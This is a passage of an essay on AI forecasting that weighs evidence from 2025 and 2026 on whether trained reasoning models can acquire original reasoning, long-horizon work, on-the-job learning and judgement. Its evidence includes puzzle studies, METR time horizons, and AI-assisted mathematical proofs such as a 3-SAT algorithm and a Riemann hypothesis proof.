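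There is good evidence that this happens. ARC tasks represent colours as numbers, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress*, a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models named the right colours without being told which number meant which, presumably because they had seen ARC data in training. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. GPT-3 had more than two thousand times as many parameters. A model that small is very unlikely to have much general reasoning ability, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 need not reflect such ability.

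However, training for the test can't explain all of this progress. ARC Prize kept its final tasks hidden, so the winning systems could not have memorised the answers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. It used an openly available language model to test guesses about each game's rules and record which ones failed. Frieder credits many separate improvements in design and training, so the score also reflects much human engineering aimed at this kind of problem. Outside benchmarks, AI systems also proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026, for which there were no published answers to learn.

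The record is also biased against critics who say AI will "never" do something, because only an AI success can settle their predictions. A list of settled predictions will therefore include the ones that failed and leave out the tasks that AI still can't do. People who say AI will "eventually" do something have the opposite advantage, because their predictions can only be settled by coming true. The critics' failed predictions still show how often they mistook a temporary weakness for a permanent one, but can't show that AI has no permanent weaknesses.

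So Karnofsky's criticism is too broad. Dreyfus and Chollet identified real weaknesses in the methods of their time before the results were known. Critics have been much worse at predicting which weaknesses would remain after the methods changed, or for how long. A forecaster should take their diagnoses of current systems seriously, but be less confident that any particular failure shows a limit that will last for decades.

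### What a fair prediction would specify

A useful prediction would specify the ability and how to create new examples to test it, preferably after developers finish training the model. It would also need a date and a list of the training methods and tools the model may use.

The scoring rules need to be chosen just as carefully. Alexander and Vitor agreed on ten tries, which tested whether a model could ever draw the right picture, while most work requires it to be right nearly every time. A fair comparison also requires stating whether the standard is an average person, an expert or a group, and whether people can use pen and paper. ARC Prize did not give its human testers a code interpreter, so it treats the results of models that had one as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

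Marcus's prediction for 2027 doesn't define what makes failures "easy to find". He could predict, for example, that an independent tester who spends an hour writing new scenes will find at least five that the best image model gets wrong more than half the time, while human illustrators get nearly all of them right. He would also have to say which extra tools or methods would count against his claim about language models.

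Even then, failing the test would matter to a forecast only if transformative AI needs the ability being tested. An image model that can't draw a five-legged dog might still design good experiments. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Those tasks would come closer to testing for the creative spark Goertzel found missing, but to score them the organisers will first have to decide how to recognise a new idea.

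## What experiments of 2025 and 2026 show about trained reasoning

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 test fairly directly the premise that trial-and-error training cannot produce some necessary ability. Developers pretrain these models, then use reinforcement learning to train them on long chains of reasoning. Researchers found puzzles on which this reasoning failed in 2025, but newer models solved mathematical problems in 2026 that people had been unable to solve for decades.

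### Puzzles that get longer

The best-known evidence of a collapse comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that an experimenter can make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, disks are stacked on one of three pegs, from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

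The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, and Claude with its reasoning mode switched off, to see how much reasoning helped.

Trained reasoning didn't help on the smallest puzzles, where models that answered without it were sometimes more accurate, but it did help on medium-sized ones. On the largest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the models approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, although they had most of their 64,000-token allowance left. When the researchers put a correct method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same size. The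 researchers suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment instead, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote. One of Lawsen's complaints, that some of the river puzzles had no solution, is plainly right. In these puzzles, N actors and their N agents must cross in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), this is possible only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Apple's boat held three people in the larger puzzles, so six pairs could never cross, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving these cases. Apple's researchers dropped them from a revised version of the paper. They also pointed out that models mostly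 failed with only three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

Lawsen's complaint about length is weaker. The list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi quickly gets very long as disks are added, and some models wrote that they would stop to avoid going on too long. But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a full solution for twelve disks fits within the output limit, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen's explanation is that they misjudged how much room they had. But a model that stops early should leave a correct partial list, and Apple found wrong moves when it checked the lists in a simulator. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255.

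Small error rates adding up over many moves explain only part of the collapse. A model that completes the 31 moves for five disks 95% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 66% of the time (0.95 to the power 255/31). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but almost every solution it tried with eight or more was wrong, so it must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles.

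The weakness may also come partly from what the models wrote down. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles they listed the moves without recording where the disks were after each one. The task resembles the numbered-ball problem, which He and colleagues' small networks solved reliably only once they had learned to write out the order after each step. If the same is true of disks, further training could remove much of the weakness.

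Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program probably appears in the training data, and that letting models use tools would be like letting a student do a calculus exam with software. That is a fair point about testing understanding, but a forecaster should care more about what models can do with tools, as with the memory systems in ARC-AGI-3. Their better argument for forecasters is that a model unable to follow a procedure step by step might also be unable to write complex software or coordinate several tools. That worry was reasonable in 2025, but it fits poorly with the long computer-checked proofs that models produced in 2026.

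### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A sceptic may suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model do more often what it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly brought out answers the original models could already reach.

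A small chance of success is enough to produce this result. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise that success rate to 60%, which would be very useful, but it would not make any new problems solvable by this measure.

However, lucky guesses can inflate the original model's score on this measure. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on programming problems, where lucky guesses are rare, so guessing can't explain all of the pattern.

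Shojaee and colleagues found a similar pattern on one set of problems but not on others. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, models with and without reasoning solved about the same number when they could write the same total amount of text. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the larger lead, because people did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one. The reason might be that models are less likely to have seen the newer problems in training. If so, models without reasoning may keep up on older problems partly by remembering the answers. The reasoning models also stayed ahead on medium-sized puzzles, however many attempts the other models made within the same total amount of text.

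Longer training produced a different result from the one Yue and colleagues reported. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the original was weak. This suggests that the earlier finding was partly due to short training runs on familiar kinds of problem, although one small model is limited evidence.

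Even if Yue and colleagues are right, this changes the forecast only modestly. Pretraining is also trial and error, so an ability that comes entirely from pretraining still comes from trial and error. It is also unclear how much a limit to answers that a model "could already reach" rules out. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, and the original model gets each one right one time in ten. It would find the whole proof once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never. If reinforcement learning raises each step to nine times in ten, the model finds the proof 12% of the time. Strictly speaking, training has added no ability, since the original model could already reach the proof, but only the trained model is useful for finding it.

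Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so a model that always fails at a task learns nothing from it. Developers must then find easier versions of the task or reward partial progress, and both require a way to tell whether an attempt is getting closer to success.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Reasoning models have also done badly on questions that look much easier than any of these. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

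The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether a model would be right every time. To pass a group, it had to answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or sixteen times without an error. They estimated the chance of this from six attempts at each question. If c of the six were correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

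C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One wrong answer in six cuts the score for that question from 1 to 1/3, and two cut it to 1/15. The score for the group is the product of its four question scores. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures are not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong at least once. We also don't know how people would do on the same measure. Four people tried one question from each group, without calculators, and were right 91% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get sixteen right in a row only about a fifth of the time. People's errors probably cluster, as the models' do, which would make the true figure higher, but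 it is quite possible that the best models are already more consistent than an ordinary person on this test.

People and models get different things wrong. Among all the candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%, and most accurate on vision, at 84%. The models showed the reverse, with 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision in the final set. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

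Kelly and colleagues' results help settle whether models make mistakes as people do, since more time should eliminate lapses of attention but not faulty shortcuts. When they let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its consistency score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. So its mistakes with text look a lot like human lapses, while its mistakes with images must have some other cause.

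Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, and together the 18 got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three questions used the same logic but produced only 11 failures. In about 8% of all wrong answers, a model either gave the usual answer to a famous riddle whose wording had been changed or accepted a false premise. One would expect odd gaps like these from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, but people sometimes make such mistakes too. When Kelly and colleagues asked about a treaty signing that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

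Enough training could probably overcome the weakness in vision, given how quickly recent models have improved. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 74% for consistency on vision questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 90%. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 31% to 62% in one update. Both newer models came out before Kelly and colleagues published any of the questions, so their developers could not have trained on them.

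Unreliability could still delay transformative AI without being a permanent limit. A system that makes a mistake in 2% of its steps will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 13% of the time, and a research project has far more than a hundred steps. Either the error rate has to fall a long way or something has to catch the errors, as a proof checker can in mathematics.

### Mathematics that people had not solved

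FrontierMath is a collection of original and very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in late 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, and had predicted 32% by the end of the year. Since the problems were new, the models could not look up the solutions. But somebody had already solved each problem to write it, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can discover anything.

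Better evidence of discovery came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n possible choices. Computer scientists had found faster methods than trying them all, but the worst-case time still grew by some fixed factor with each added variable. According to the hypothesis, every method would need at least 2^(δn) time in the worst case, for some constant δ greater than zero. The new algorithms need only 2^o(n), which means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Many results that depended on the hypothesis therefore lost their support.

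In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This is hard to explain as imitation, because most experts had believed that no such algorithm existed, so nobody had written one down for the model to copy. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could evidently follow the idea even though they had failed to find it themselves.

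A list of successes can refute the claim that trained models never have new ideas. We can't infer from it how often they have them, or whether they find only the ideas that suit them, because AI companies choose which results to release and say much less about the problems their models failed on.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem, because mathematicians considered it one of the most important open questions in their field long before AI could attempt it. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In Aaronson's simple version, the number of primes up to n is close to what one would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, and the error is never much more than the square root of n. For example, nearly 38 billion of the first trillion numbers are prime. If the hypothesis is true, the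 best standard estimate of that count is off by at most about a million.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude, according to Forshaw (2026) in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* He published only code for the proof checker Lean, not an ordinary paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). In an independent check, all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and a second, independently written checker found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

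The mathematics gives some idea of who contributed what. The proof descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which comes down to counting the points on certain curves. Suppose you can build a function that has at most D zeros in total, and that has a zero at each of the N points you want to count. Suppose also that each of these zeros is repeated M times, as x = 0 is repeated three times in x³. Then N × M cannot exceed D, so

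N ≤ D/M

and the more often the zeros repeat, the tighter the limit on N. Repeated zeros are easy to recognise with calculus, because the function's derivatives vanish there too. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Alpöge compares looking for one to differentiating a whole number.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that appeared in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested applying an operation called a theta lift about √X times in succession, with each application having the same effect as one more repetition of a zero. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and said Claude had made dozens of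 suggestions like it. The final stages also relied on an area of number theory in which he had little expertise.

Alpöge's starting point also depended partly on AI. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks many people have misread it. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work throughout, and Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, this guidance would have been unnecessary. The proof also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years, and Marcus notes that medicine and business have nothing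 like it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an astonishing result from a special-purpose system that led to little else.

Marcus is probably right that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Choosing the problem, noticing that two ideas might belong together and recognising the right setting for them are a large part of research. But nobody has reported giving the same model the same problem without Alpöge, so we can't tell whether his help was necessary or only saved time. Anthropic's account of the 3-SAT algorithm makes it harder to argue that a model always needs such help. The comparison with Deep Blue seems strained, because Deep Blue was built only to play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software and answer questions. Lean is special-purpose, but it checks proofs and did not suggest the chain of theta lifts.

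The exact division of credit is not very important to the second premise. If Alpöge's account is accurate, a trained model had several original ideas that he had not had, so he did not do all the reasoning. A model that needs a human partner may, however, fall short of automating research.

Aaronson takes the proof as a rebuke to people who belittle language models. In the title of his post, he credits it to "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics coined in 2021 for systems that string words together without understanding them, and he added a note explaining that this was sarcastic. He does not discuss how much Alpöge contributed. He also observes that none of the AI results with Lean proofs had needed a retraction by then, while several without them had. This partly supports Marcus, because the models still make mistakes and seem to need formal checking to make their mathematics dependable.

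Mowshowitz's reading is the furthest from Marcus's. He reports that the expected date of a proof on a forecasting site was still 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He allows that many forecasters don't update their predictions, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regarded the Riemann hypothesis as the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argues that because people had singled out this problem beforehand, sceptics can no longer suggest, as they could before November, that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

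Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Marcus would not necessarily disagree, and says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. They disagree about how much people can test. Marcus has in mind biology, business and robotics, where formal checking is difficult, while Yudkowsky has in mind AI research itself, where developers can measure whether a new method produces a better model. If Yudkowsky is right, Marcus's observation is less reassuring, because a system that is good only at checkable work might help build one that is good at everything else.

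### What is left of the second premise

If the missing ability is original reasoning in general, it is no longer plausible that no amount of trial and error can produce it. An algorithm that experts thought impossible and a new route to the Riemann hypothesis are original by any ordinary standard. A critic could say that Lean and mathlib did part of the work, but that objection is about which tools a trained model needs, not whether training can produce new ideas.

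The milder view, that such reasoning would cost too much to train, is also much weaker now for mathematics, because companies have already paid to train it. It could still be true of reasoning that people can score only after months or years, because training it would require the long horizons behind Cotra's highest estimates of training cost.

The strongest remaining part of the objection is the worry that nobody can arrange enough training attempts with a usable score. The greatest successes are in mathematics and algorithms, where a program can check a model's answers. This could be because a shortage of scores is the main obstacle in other subjects, or because developers simply started with the subjects that are easiest to train on. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because almost all of them, including those that found weaknesses, used questions with known answers,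 a simulator or a proof checker. They therefore mostly tested reasoning on the kinds of task that are easiest to train on.

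## Skills that are hard to practise by trial and error

Trial-and-error training needs tasks that a model can attempt many times and a way to score each attempt. Much human work lacks both, unlike mathematics and programming. Karnofsky concedes that giving an AI enough tries at the key tasks may be "prohibitively difficult". In 2021 he thought fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data and environments, while forty seemed long enough for big progress. He therefore saw the difficulty mainly as a reason to doubt the earliest dates.

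The abilities that seem hardest to practise by trial and error are finishing projects that last months, learning a job while doing it, and judging work that no program can check. By late 2026, models had improved far more at long projects than at judging such work.

### Projects that last months

Cotra's main argument for long horizons was that evolution selected among learners only about once a generation. Over hundreds of millions of generations, it produced animals such as dogs, which can learn over several months to herd sheep or guide a blind person.

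Comparing learners may not have to take as long as it took evolution. Evolution could not favour a young animal for learning well, whereas a dog trainer may spot a quick learner within days. Cotra also notes that people can plan much further ahead than one generation, so some abilities that evolution produced work over longer periods than those over which it selected.

One way she suggested to shorten the attempts was to have people reward good early steps. A second model can learn from a fairly small number of ratings to predict what the raters would say, and then score millions of attempts. This works only if people can recognise a good early step.

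Another approach was to have the model practise short steps and chain them together. Developers can then train it to reach the chain's conclusion directly, and use the improved model to build longer chains. DeepMind used essentially this method for AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and go.

Skills may transfer from short tasks to long ones. A model that practises arithmetic on longer and longer numbers may learn the general rules and then handle numbers of any length. Cotra used a calculation to show how much transfer could matter. Suppose that a share q of the training examples last one second, the same share of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average example lasts 15 minutes if q is 80%, but 4.4 years if q is 20%, in which case training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

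### What splitting a task saves

Cotra's figures can also show what splitting a task would save. Her hypothetical model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. A million attempts at a one-minute task therefore take

10^6 attempts × 60 seconds × 10^16 FLOP per second = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

and cost about $6 million. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or 1.8 million seconds. A million attempts at a three-month project would take 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP and cost $180 billion, or 30,000 times as much. Training a model from scratch would take far more than a million attempts, but the ratio would be the same.

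Splitting the project into 500 one-hour pieces saves computation only if the pieces resemble each other. If the model needs a million attempts at every piece, the total amount of practice is the same. But if there are just 20 kinds of piece, a million attempts at each kind would cost $7.2 billion, which is 25 times less than practising the whole project.

But splitting up the project can also be a long task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guesses that it might take two months to divide a six-month project into parts that workers can do without knowing the whole plan. At that ratio, a three-month project would take one month to plan. The table shows what happens if the model also has to practise the planning, with a million attempts at each item unless otherwise stated.

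| What the model practises | FLOP | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| A one-minute task | 6 × 10^23 | $6 million |
| The whole three-month project | 1.8 × 10^28 | $180 billion |
| 20 kinds of one-hour piece | 7.2 × 10^26 | $7.2 billion |
| The same pieces, plus a month of planning | 6.7 × 10^27 | $67 billion |
| The same pieces, plus a thousand attempts at the planning | 7.3 × 10^26 | $7.3 billion |

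Learning the component skills of a long task separately saves little compute if planning takes as much practice as those skills do. In 2020 Cotra suggested that planning might need much less practice, because long-term strategies can be simple. She imagined a robot that earns a reward only after walking left for 10,000 steps. The robot can learn the difficult part, walking, in short attempts, and needs long attempts only to learn which of two directions to walk in. Choosing a research plan is presumably much harder than choosing a direction.

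Splitting a long task into pieces also lets errors build up. To have an even chance of getting all 500 pieces right, a model could fail only about one piece in 720, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Scoring each piece separately may reward work that isn't worth doing. For example, a chemist could run a flawless experiment every day for three months, and score well on each one, while testing an idea that a colleague would have abandoned in the first week.

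These calculations cover only the model's computation. More computing power can speed that up, but it can't make cells grow faster. If the project is a laboratory experiment that takes three months, a million attempts require a million three-month experiments.

In her 2026 post, Cotra argues that tasks should get easier to split up as they get longer. People can hardly divide an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. They can divide a month of software work fairly well, and they nearly always divide projects that take years. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that AI agents able to do 80-hour tasks reliably could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. Some long tasks may also be impossible to divide, such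 as a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that trained models can complete, based on how long each task would take a human expert. This "time horizon" is different from the horizon length in Cotra's formula, which is how long a model must work during training before anyone can score an attempt.

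METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person takes, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

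The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In January 2026, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. However, METR's estimate for Opus had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

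In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new test that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would go from 40-hour tasks to 500-hour tasks, or three months of work, in about thirteen months.

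The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the time horizons. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. A remaining possible problem is that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

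Doubling the length of a task also need not add the same difficulty at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, each doubling added roughly the same difficulty, which makes the recent progress harder to dismiss.

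The trend is good evidence against the claim that models cannot do long tasks because they cannot practise them enough. Much of the ability probably transferred from shorter tasks, because training on week-long ones would be slow and expensive. It is hard to say how much, because developers rarely disclose how long their training tasks are.

But most of the tasks behind METR's figures are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who would take longer than an employee familiar with it. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. It expects time horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable tasks.

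### Learning on the job

Most employees become useful by learning how a particular workplace operates. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models could not do this. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were.

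Developers could train a model on any common task, but Patel later pointed out that jobs are full of small tasks specific to one workplace. His example was recognising a type of immune cell on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. A person can learn this from a few examples, but building a separate training process for it would make little sense.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He thought they were like a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, but even more extreme. He said that another student who practises for 100 hours and also does well would probably have the better career.

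He also suggested training on long tasks with a "value function", which estimates how well an attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Training could then correct a mistake before the task finished. The value function still has to be trained to recognise promising situations, and a new field of research may have few finished projects to train it on.

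Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a more basic criticism on Patel's podcast that September. He said language models learn what a person would say, but not what would happen as a result. He wanted systems with goals that learn continually from the consequences of their own actions, as a squirrel does, without a separate training phase. This is almost the reverse of the objection Karnofsky recorded, because Sutton thinks language models get too little trial and error.

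None of this implies a delay beyond Cotra's median forecast of 2052. Patel guessed that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as people do. Sutskever thought a system that learned as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

By late 2026, models could keep notes as they worked, but notes help most with lessons that are easy to put into words. GPT-6 Astra had also learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 from less experience than people need. These games are short, though, so the result does not show whether a model would still be improving after six months in a job.

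Improvement from one model to the next is different from a single model learning on the job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Most of that improvement probably came from new models rather than from one model getting better as it played.

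AI companies may also be able to make up for slow learning by running many copies of a model. If a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person, 10,000 copies could gather it in a tenth of the time the person takes. The company could then train the next version on that practice. This would suit common jobs such as customer service, where copies face similar problems and customers can rate the results. It would be less useful for a new scientific question, where each attempt may be slow and nobody knows yet what a good answer looks like.

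### Judgement that no program can check

Researchers need judgement to choose a question, decide whether a surprising result is a mistake, and know when to give up. They rarely get quick or clear feedback on these choices.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It would help to know how many human-designed tests the same staff would have rejected. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for training too, because developers would like to use models to score work that programs can't check. If the models are poor judges, people have to do more of the scoring.

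Evidence from real work also suggests that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to their colleagues. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including these two, met the standard for an employee.

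Some of these failures may have little to do with judgement. Many models misread positions in images on Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of easy questions, and a model that does this will probably also struggle to lay out a chart. The models may also have done some tasks well, which an average of 65% would not show.

AI companies still rely heavily on people in their own research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how much help the models needed, because a brief correction and a complete redesign may both count. A company may also want engineers to supervise changes that a model could have made alone.

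In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. But in November, The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that agents completed only 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Both reports can be true if the agents can do some long tasks but often fail at shorter ones. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

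The technology writer Ramez Naam sees a very large gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimates that the tasks models can finish 80% of the time are 33 times longer on METR-style benchmarks than in OpenAI's internal records, and 41 times longer than in Google's, for models of similar ability. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the benchmark lengths from the models' scores on other tests, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

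A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would close in about eighteen months if AI improved at real work as fast as it does on the benchmarks, doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, progress on work that programs can check doesn't reliably predict progress on other work.

Developers have some ways to train a model's judgement without a program that checks it. Experts can rate research proposals, although the model may then learn what impresses experts instead of what leads to discoveries. Developers could also train a model only on papers published before a certain year, ask it which questions looked promising, and compare its answers with what researchers later found. That would provide many scores quickly, but none for original questions that everybody overlooked.

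AI's poor judgement may also matter less while people can supply the judgement it lacks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

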